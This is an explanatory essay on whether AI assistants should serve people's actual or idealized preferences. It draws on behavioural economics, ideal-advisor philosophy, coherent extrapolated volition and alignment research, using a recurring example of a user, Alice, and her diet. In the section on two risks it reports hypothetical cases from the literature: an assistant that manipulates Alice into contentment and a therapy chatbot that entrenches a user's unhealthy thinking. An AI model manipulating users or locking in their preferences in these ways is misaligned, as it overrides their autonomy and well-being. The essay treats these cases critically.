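# Should AI systems serve people as they are or as they ideally would act?

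## The question: how to read people's choices and which preferences to serve

AI systems that act for people, such as chat assistants, recommendation feeds and shopping agents, have to work out what those people want. Much of their evidence is behaviour, such as what people click, order, ask for and rate highly. But people make mistakes, give in to temptation and change their minds, so what they do can differ from what they would choose with better information or more time to think. Should the system serve people as they are, or as they would act at their best? Economists and philosophers argued over versions of this question long before it came up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. None of these fields has an agreed answer.

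*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food. Refusing would override her current instruction, but complying would make her earlier request useless in the very situation she made it for.

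A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what she chooses or does. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked. An *idealized preference* is what she would want under better conditions, such as full information, reflection, or freedom from temptation, and the conditions need naming each time. Alice's case is hard to classify because her advance request for a refusal and her burger order are each both a statement and a choice.

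Revealed preferences can also shift for reasons that have little to do with what people want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, 86% to 96% were. Both ranges probably reflect more than how many employees wanted to save.

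### Two separate decisions

Alice's order raises two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is which model of Alice the system should use to infer what she wants from what she does. A *rational model* represents what someone with her goals would do if she made no mistakes. A *descriptive model* is meant to predict what she actually does, including her mistakes. The second decision is which of her preferences the system should serve once it has inferred them.

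Machine learning researchers usually settle the interpretive decision with something close to a rational model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the common version, *noisy rationality* (also called Boltzmann rationality), in which the probability of a choice *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

Here E[U(*c*)] is the value the person can expect from choice *c*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Alice orders fast food every Friday because she is tired, a noisily rational model will tend to attribute the pattern to a preference for fast food, since random mistakes would not keep happening on Fridays.

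Beshears and colleagues separate the two decisions. They first estimate a behavioural model of everything that drives choice, including whatever produces mistakes. They then add explicit normative assumptions about which parts of that model represent the person's real interests. They also show why these assumptions are necessary. Suppose a task lowers a person's satisfaction by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, and she gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. Well in advance, the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 to her, so she plans to do it. On the day, the loss counts in full, the total is −4 + 3 = −1, and she backs out. She would accept a binding commitment if offered one beforehand, but without one she never does the task. The descriptive model fits her perfectly and still yields two contradictory sets of revealed preferences. Alice's standing order to refuse her is a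 commitment of this kind that she set up herself.

The table crosses the two decisions, taking "idealized" to mean what Alice would want if she were free of temptation.

| | Serve her actual preferences | Serve her idealized preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rational model of Alice | Takes each order at face value and offers more of the same | Aims at what she would want on reflection, but treats her orders as evidence of it, and so offers more of the same |
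| Descriptive model of Alice | Foresees the Friday craving and has the burger ready, which indulges the lapse; if a seller profits from each order, the same forecast can exploit it | Foresees the Friday craving and helps her keep to her plan, which corrects the lapse |

An accurate model of someone's mistakes therefore does not determine what a system does with them. Exploiting Alice's mistakes serves only the seller. It is in the column for actual preferences because Alice ordered food and received it, which looks like service from the outside.

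A platform that means well can also misread its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes the bowl will be taken away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive part, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking part, which weighs whether to stay. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive part, but because there is one, a platform that cares only about users' welfare can lengthen sessions and leave people worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative choice to count the forward-looking part's preferences as the real ones. They also warn against overcorrecting, since a host who sees an empty salad bowl can safely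 refill it.

### How much idealizing

"Idealized" preferences can involve very different amounts of correction. The mildest version keeps a person's goals and corrects only mistakes in how she pursues them. If Alice is cutting down on salt and orders a soup without knowing how salty it is, an assistant that suggests a less salty one corrects her choice without changing what she cares about.

Even this can go further than it seems. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) examines a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for health surveys. The method fits a descriptive model of how people choose between risky options, with one parameter for extra sensitivity to losses and two for distorted probabilities. It then keeps the estimated values of the outcomes but resets all three parameters to 1, so that the model describes someone who chooses consistently by expected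 value. Sugden doubts that the result is anyone's *true* preference. Someone who wins a prize might have to choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. She may take the gamble if she sees both options as gains, but may not want to risk the €100 if she thinks of it as already hers. Neither view is a mistake, so there is no error to correct. Sugden finds the method easier to defend as a way for public bodies to produce consistent figures while acknowledging the judgement involved. His objection is weak in the soup case, where Alice got a plain fact wrong, but stronger in the burger case, where nobody hid anything from her.

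A stronger idealization is based on the ends a person would have if she were informed and had reflected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry motivates it with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, he stays, because he has no conception of either life. His choice tells us little about which life would suit him. Ideal-advisor theories are idealizations of this kind, based on what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self. But full information may not lead a person to sensible ends. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Timing is also a problem. If a fully informed Alice would crave lentils but the real Alice does not, serving her lentils tonight satisfies no desire she has.

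It is also not obvious which of Alice's wants reflection should favour. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish momentary urges, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can all conflict at once. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) sensibly cautions that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically beat a strong ordinary one, which is a reason not to rank wants from shallow to deep and always side with the deeper. For example, if Alice badly wants a particular dinner, a vague wish to be someone who likes kale does not override that.

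The strongest version judges people's ends by an outside standard, whatever they would think of them, so it is a stretch to say that it serves their preferences. Philosophers' objective-list theories supply such standards. They hold that things like knowledge or friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics call these theories élitist. Defenders can reply that autonomy can be on the list, and that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it. For example, an assistant could be right about Alice's health and still be wrong to refuse her order.

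Researchers already build such standards into tests of AI systems, sometimes with little comment. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test in which a user neutrally describes two options, one pleasant now and one better in the long run. A reply scores 0, "fully aligned", if it clearly recommends the long-term option, and 100 if it argues enthusiastically for the immediately pleasant one. The user has expressed no preference, so the ranking comes from the people who wrote the test.

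### Gabriel's six targets

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system might align with, and finds problems with each.

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do. Literal obedience gives King Midas his golden touch, and Alice has issued two instructions that conflict.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what she means. That is better, but people can intend things out of ignorance or malice.
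3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers. The data are there to use, but many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little.
4. Ideal preferences, which Gabriel calls informed preferences or desires: it does what she would want if rational and informed. Somebody has to decide how to correct the observed preferences, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself.
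5. Interests: it does what is objectively best for her. Gabriel sees fairly wide agreement on the core elements of well-being, but her interests do not settle what she owes to others.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. This makes room for justice and rights, and leaves open whose values count.

The choice between serving people as they are and as they ideally would act is mainly between revealed and ideal preferences, with interests at the far end of the list. The list covers stated preferences under instructions and intentions rather than separately. Gabriel favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse, largely because AI systems affect more than one person. That doesn't solve Alice's problem, since her dinner mostly affects only her. But one of Gabriel's arguments applies directly to her. People can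 be mistaken in what they do and believe, so no amount of data about their choices can establish what a system should serve.

Alignment researchers have often treated people's preferences as a stand-in for their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and judged that 82% did this and 79% never said what they meant by values. They also report that 53% treated values as fixed over time, but this figure is less reliable because pairs of readers agreed on that point only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

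### Two risks

*Manipulation* is influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement or bypasses it, though philosophers dispute the exact boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and each has trouble with familiar cases. The idea that manipulation must be hidden, for instance, fits misdirection but not nagging, which is hard to miss. A friend who wants Alice to eat better might manipulate her by making her feel guilty for wanting a burger. The same tactic could be useful to a system that serves an idealized Alice, and she would have trouble objecting, because the system could attribute her objection to the lapse it is correcting. Nudges, which change how options appear without removing any, are gentler but also disputed. Steering Alice for her own good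 is a form of *paternalism* even when it is open and honest.

*Entrenchment* means making a person's present mistakes or passing wants harder to outgrow. The refilled chip bowl is a mild case. Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious one, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie approves of at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Because the chatbot is trained to score well by that early standard, it encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Researchers who formally model changing preferences call this lock-in. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a related worry, that assistants with access only to revealed preferences may satisfy short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being.

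An assistant can manipulate people without any ideal of their better selves, and it can entrench a passing want while trying to serve their ideals. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well, and she ends up content with a routine that would have horrified her at the start. An assistant serving Alice's ideals could entrench a passing want by holding her for years to a diet she chose in one anxious week.

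### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Philosophical argument can help test whether a standard gives believable answers in cases like the monk's, but it can't establish how often such cases arise. Proofs show what follows from stated assumptions. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even preferring simpler explanations cannot rule out that a person is choosing the opposite of what she wants. Experiments can test whether a system follows a person's goal or a conflicting temptation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a judge receives a simulated or real user's long-term goal and a conflicting immediate preference, then checks whether later replies drift from the goal.

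Records of real use show unstaged behaviour, but seldom whether people were glad of it afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies such use, a tired user asks an assistant to "just decide for me". A preference model, which scores replies by how well people are likely to rate them, gives 0.838 to a reply that does so. Surveys collect stated preferences, including conflicting ones. Alice asked for two things that *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists as separate categories: AI that does as it is told and AI that advocates for health.

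## Philosophical arguments for and against serving idealized preferences

The case for idealizing usually starts with people who would not benefit from getting what they want. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks holds gin, but it holds petrol. Giving it to him would not help him. In another example, from *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot built by mischievous aliens and feels nothing. If Alfred knew that, he would stop caring about its happiness. Both men want something only because they have a fact wrong, so one might conclude that what is good for them is what they would want if they had the facts right.

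In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. If Alice's taste for fast food would fade once she had pictured its effects on her health often enough, it would not be rational. Brandt wanted the test to use only facts and logic so that it would not depend on anyone's values.

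A simple version of the idea goes wrong because well-informed people don't need some of the things that ignorant people need. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares these theories with a proposal for AI called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no desire to do so because she already knows.

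### An advisor, not a model to copy

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by changing what the ideal self decides. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning. In his account, A's good is what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to take A's place, regardless of what A+ wants for himself now.

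Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make that worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to drink clear fluids instead, even knowing how little he will enjoy them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton uses the comparison to argue that interests explain differences in how people's lives go. Both men acted on their wants, but only Tad's wants matched his interests, and Lonnie would have felt no better for believing that milk was good for him.

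Michael Smith proposed a similar model for reasons to act, and his best-known example shows how copying an ideal self can do harm. In the version retold in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016), a squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player walks over, she will not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent, so her ideal self would advise her to leave the court and calm down.

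The same gap appears in ordinary shopping. An ideal Alice might keep chocolate in the house for guests and never eat it herself. If an assistant bought whatever ideal Alice would buy, the real Alice would soon eat the chocolate. Good advice depends on an accurate picture of her weaknesses, so an assistant that serves her ideals especially needs a descriptive model of how she actually behaves.

The advisor also has to know which of a person's desires to correct and which to accept. Tubert proposes looking at what each desire rests on. Someone may want to catch the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If that belief is false, the desire to catch the bus should be dropped too. A desire that rests on no other desire can't be faulty in this way, so the advisor treats it as part of the person's circumstances. Alice's craving for a burger rests on no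 other desire, so her advisor has to take it as given. Tubert's test doesn't settle how much weight the craving should have relative to her health.

Philosophers disagree about whether everyone's ideal advisor would want the same things. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith said that something is desirable only if everyone would converge on wanting it once their desires and beliefs were immune to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he now thinks that the book's argument for this view of value fails. Railton never needed convergence, because he expects interests to differ as people and their situations do. He accepts that some people may need repulsive things to flourish, and would rather call those things immoral than deny that they are good for anyone. An AI assistant guided by Railton's kind of advisor would still need separate limits to protect other people.

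### Comparing whole lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because some lives can't be judged without living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to judge another. A monk who has never left the monastery can't tell what a cook's life would be like for him. If he becomes a cook, he can no longer find out what the monastery is like for someone who has known nothing else.

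Sobel considers an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane may not help, because anyone enough like the original person might go mad. In 1995, Connie Rosati added a related doubt that appreciating some facts may take a particular character. Nobody can have every character at once, so "fully informed" may not describe any possible person.

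The most promising reply to Sobel's argument is to demand less accuracy of the judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern surveys this debate and points out that the argument requires the judge never to make a mistake, a standard that no way of judging lives could meet. Stephen Campbell, in one of the replies Gwern collects, compares judging lives to ranking ice cream flavours, which people manage well enough without precision. Anton Tupa, in another, denies that judging a life requires taking up its point of view. These replies work better for an assistant than for a theory of what a person's good *is*. An assistant that compares a soup with a burger can make some errors and still be useful, but a definition of well-being fails if it gives wrong answers.

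Sobel also objects that there are too many advisors. Alice's outlook changes as she ages, so she has one ideal self at 30 and another at 60, and they may disagree. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion to simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting points, and let them vote and trade like a parliament. The essay concedes that no member would have lived every life, and that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". It may be more honest to accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. Railton allows for ties, where several sets of wants are equally good for someone.

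### The same facts, told differently

In 1988 J. David Velleman raised a problem for Brandt that matters for AI. People always learn facts in some form, such as a table, a photograph or a story, and different forms can leave the same person with different desires. Alice might ignore a statistic about heart disease but give up burgers after watching a film of heart surgery. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't settle which one should count, and choosing the one that produces the right desires assumes we already know which desires are right.

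Railton saw a version of this difficulty and gave two reasons for hope. First, small changes in belief seem to have fairly definite effects, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A large change could be many small ones added together if their order makes no difference, though Railton called this "a big 'if'". Second, people who come to share beliefs tend to come to share desires. He also warned that giving someone the information needed to discover his interests may change those interests.

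Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* offers a more practical reply. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what he would ask for if he learned that his preferences were circular. If the answer varies widely with how the helper explains this to him, the helper should fall back on something simpler, such as what he would pick if offered all three at once, what he would most enjoy, or letting him choose while making sure that none of it is poisonous. This concedes Velleman's point that the idealized answer can depend on the explanation, and limits the harm by not idealizing in those cases. But a system can only apply the rule if it tries several explanations, and a system that picks just one can steer Alice without saying anything false.

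### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about decisions such as whether to have a child. Paul argues that people can't know what such an experience will be like until they have it, and that it may also change what they care about. More information beforehand therefore doesn't solve the problem. Paul suggests choosing partly by whether one wants to discover that new life and the preferences that come with it.

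*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who proposed CEV, gives a reason to resist this view in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge his possible futures by his current values.

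Always deferring to the later self would justify the heroin, and would justify the assistant soothing Alice into contentment with a diet she would once have hated. Always deferring to the present self avoids both results but keeps the monk in his monastery. Anyone who builds a formal model that treats one self's preferences as a "privileged reward" has to make the same choice. It seems better to judge each case by how the change came about, though that requires a standard beyond either self's preferences.

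### Why listen to a stranger?

Full information might change Alice so much that she would barely recognize the fully informed self who is supposed to advise her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition at stake, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. This intuition draws people to desire-based theories, so a desire-based theory that violates it loses much of its appeal.

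Sobel worries that an ideal self, used to perfect knowledge, might see the real person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky replies that the ideal self would probably react this way because it measures gains and losses from its own position, and people typically weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains. Such judgements are already inconsistent, so any coherent idealization would have to judge the outcomes themselves instead. That may prevent the ideal self from advising death, but it can be perfectly fair to the real person and still care about different things than she does.

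Railton has a partial answer. The advisor considers Alice's existing tastes and her ability to acquire new ones, so the advice should fit her. If she already doubts that something is good for her, learning that she would reject it if she were fully informed gives her more reason to doubt. This works best when someone can explain the advice and she finds it convincing.

David Enoch, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, asked in 2005 why we should idealize preferences at all. A flat battery is a fault in a watch only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If something is good for Alice merely *because* her informed self wants it, it is unclear why informing her makes her wants more trustworthy. Railton can reply that facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only identifies them. But then the ideal self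 is mainly a way of finding out what is good for Lonnie, and a competent doctor might do that just as well.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealization to all of humanity. He was asking what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could make it pursue any goal they chose. He distrusted short lists of moral principles, since the programmers might get them wrong and people would then be stuck with the result. His proposal was to have the AI work out what people would want under better conditions:

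- If they knew more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters, he wants box B.
- If they thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week of thought.
- If they were more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as his wish.
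- If they had grown up further together. The AI should model how people influence each other, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a result: *spread* (unpredictability), *muddle* (self-contradiction), and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now). A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the results were too chaotic overall,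 the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

He revised these rules within two days because he feared that requiring so much agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He also stressed that CEV was only a starting point for finding out what people would want an AI to do, and that the answer might be something other than CEV.

Bostrom's proposal for settling disagreements by parliament starts negotiations from a baseline in which each member has a random chance of becoming dictator. This gives a lot of power to people who want to harm others, a flaw that Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing years later. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that everyone else would create a heaven, and that the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. If heaven counts as +1, the baseline is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 ×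 100 = −0.01 to the majority, so they would do better to hand over everything in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator baseline, and added that humans probably shouldn't try to implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) anyway. Arbital presents CEV as a target for a later, very advanced AI, after an earlier AI has done a more limited task.

For today's assistants, Yudkowsky's advice to human helpers is more useful than CEV itself. He thinks a friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for grave danger. He doesn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that grants a deadly wish as soon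 as he tells it to stop warning him. Yudkowsky meant these limits for people and expected a superintelligence to need different ones, but an assistant with an incomplete model of Alice is much closer to the friend. It could remind her of her earlier request and then order the burger.

### Leaving the reflection to people

Other alignment researchers would rather have people do their own reflecting. They think AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and keep options open in the meantime. People, rather than competitive pressure to deploy a system, should determine when and how AI takes part. This approach avoids having to define an ideal self and prevents AI from finishing people's moral reasoning without their knowledge.

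This approach assumes that people left to themselves will reflect well. Arbital describes a hypothetical civilization that modifies its members' brains and accidentally ends up in permanent bliss. On a smaller scale, someone might try to find her true values mostly by listening to one charismatic friend. An AI that foresees a bad result could warn her without taking over, but it would need some view of what good reflection looks like to decide when to warn her. So the approach still requires a little idealization of how people reflect, though not of what they conclude.

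### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that actual and ideal preferences are both the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, and that some values may share no common scale. If so, there may be no complete ranking for a system to uncover, and no inner rational agent like the one some welfare economists look for beneath people's mistakes. Preferences also vary with time and context, and when they conflict, it is unclear what it means to align a system with the person. Requiring the person to be rational doesn't help much, because expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

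"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each system with the standards that suit its role. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Human jobs already work roughly like this. A waiter brings Alice the burger she orders, while a dietitian she has hired talks her out of it. Both can do their jobs without a theory of her true self.

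But a general-purpose assistant is both waiter and dietitian, and people have had little time to agree on what a good one does. Negotiating the standards may also require idealization. If people bargain for what they now want, the standards will contain their present mistakes and reflect who has the most power. If the standards are those that people would accept under fair conditions, somebody has to idealize the conditions. One clear advantage of the proposal is still that Alice can read a public rule about standing orders before she gives one, which she can't do with a private model of her better self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their case as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and it is more convincing as a criticism of relying on preferences than as a finished alternative.

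### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should do more than avoid harm. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper. It compares current alignment work to twentieth-century psychology, which focused more on illness than on living well. Positive alignment means building systems that stay safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Human flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between cultures and individuals.

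This looks like the objective-list approach, but Laukkonen and colleagues also want flourishing to be "user-authored". They warn that the project could become paternalistic if a system hides its values and nudges everyone towards them. They distinguish *consented guidance*, where users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*, where someone else sets or enforces those goals. Anyone who wants a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

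They also suggest that giving models something good to aim at may prevent faults such as sycophancy, which developers would otherwise have to fix one by one as they appear. They support this with an analogy to psychology, where positive methods have reduced some psychiatric symptoms. The hypothesis is reasonable, but findings about patients are weak evidence about how language models will behave.

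Consent answers the charge of paternalism better than any list of what is good for people, and Alice's request that her assistant refuse her fast food is a good example of guidance by consent. But letting the user decide doesn't settle what the assistant should do when she cancels that request. Alice could have helped by saying at the start how the arrangement can be changed, for instance that she can cancel it on any morning but not while ordering dinner.

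## Arguments over nudging and paternalism

Alice asked her assistant to steer her, but most people who encounter a default setting or a ranked list never asked to be steered. Someone still had to choose the default or the order of the list. Economists and legal scholars have argued since the early 2000s about whether the person making that decision may use it to improve other people's choices.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the argument its modern form. Their paper *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) describes the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange it to leave customers best off, arrange it at random, or try to make customers as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein expect nobody to defend the last two options, and conclude that some paternalism is unavoidable. They call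 their version libertarian because customers can still take any of the food.

They make the same case about retirement plans. An employer has to decide what happens to employees who never return the enrollment form, and "no law of nature" sets their savings at zero. Requiring everyone to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because many employees would rather not choose.

A planner can also do more than the minimum. The director might put the desserts somewhere else, so that diners have to get up again after their meal. Thaler and Sunstein accept this arrangement as long as the desserts are easy to find, because some diners would eat a cake if it were in front of them but would be glad of a little help resisting it. In standard economics, by contrast, moving the desserts makes dessert eaters worse off and helps nobody.

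A cafeteria director has to choose some layout, but that doesn't make paternalism unavoidable. She could choose the layout that speeds up the queue, which wouldn't be paternalistic by Thaler and Sunstein's definition because that requires the aim of making people better off. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound objects that calling paternalism inevitable is a framing trick, since people tend to accept a question as it is put to them. The essay also warns that mild measures lead to harsher ones. Banning smoking on aeroplanes once looked like the moderate position, and later banning it in bars did. Smoking bans are weak evidence about cafeterias, though, because smoking also harms bystanders.

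### Kinds of paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only to make sure that a person is acting knowingly and freely. *Hard paternalism* sometimes allows interference even when he is. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist might stop him. In everyday use "soft" often means gentle, so people call nudges soft even when they steer someone who knows all the facts.

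Paternalism can also be about means or about ends. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) uses the common labels *weak* for interfering with how people pursue their goals and *strong* for interfering with goals that someone considers mistaken. If Alice's assistant briefly holds her soup order to check that she knows how salty the soup is, that is soft paternalism. Refusing an order she fully understands because she is trying to lower her blood pressure is hard paternalism about means. Refusing it on the grounds that health ought to matter more to her than pleasure is hard paternalism about ends.

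Mill objected to hard paternalism of both kinds. His harm principle lets society compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and he wrote that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Tuzet 2025, *Legal nudges*). Nudges don't compel anyone, so the principle doesn't directly forbid them. But Mill's reasons for the principle are also reasons to be wary of nudges. He thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do, and that they develop judgement by using it.

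The philosopher Sarah Conly takes nearly the opposite view in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that if people's errors are as predictable as psychologists have found, the state should sometimes remove the bad option, and she would ban cigarettes. Her paternalism is coercive, but only about means. A ban has to serve goals people already have, it has to work, and its benefits have to exceed its costs. She thinks nudges manipulate people and still fail to protect many of them. How gentle a policy is therefore doesn't determine whether it respects people's goals, since one of Conly's bans could serve those goals and a nudge could push people towards something they don't want.

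Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that whether to ban, nudge or leave people alone should depend on facts about the choosers. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for a ban gets stronger. If people differ, nudges often do better, because those with good reasons to choose differently still can. If they differ and are also well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone. This approach is reasonable if welfare is all that matters, but someone who values choosing for herself need not accept that. It also requires somebody to know who is making a mistake.

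### Better off by whose judgement?

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible". Their 2008 book *Nudge* aimed to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The later phrase suggests that nudges would correct only how people pursue their goals, not the goals themselves. But it can't refer to whatever people choose, since their choices change with how the options are arranged, such as the food on a cafeteria counter.

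Thaler and Sunstein argue for nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, conclude that this standard has to refer to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They call the attempt to recover these idealized preferences from flawed choices *preference purification*.

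Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a true preference to recover. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same mug or the same cash. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clearer. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs whatever the household thinks of them, whereas no similar measure ranks cake and fruit.

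They then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He would ignore the display if reasoning could settle which is better all things considered, but it may not be able to. If it can't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking the more prominent one, and the director can't learn from him where Joe would really want the cake to go.

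Infante and colleagues say that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, an error-free reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with it. Psychologists have studied the errors in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would come to have complete and consistent preferences. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. But the reflective system evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic one when it gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect the reflective system to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

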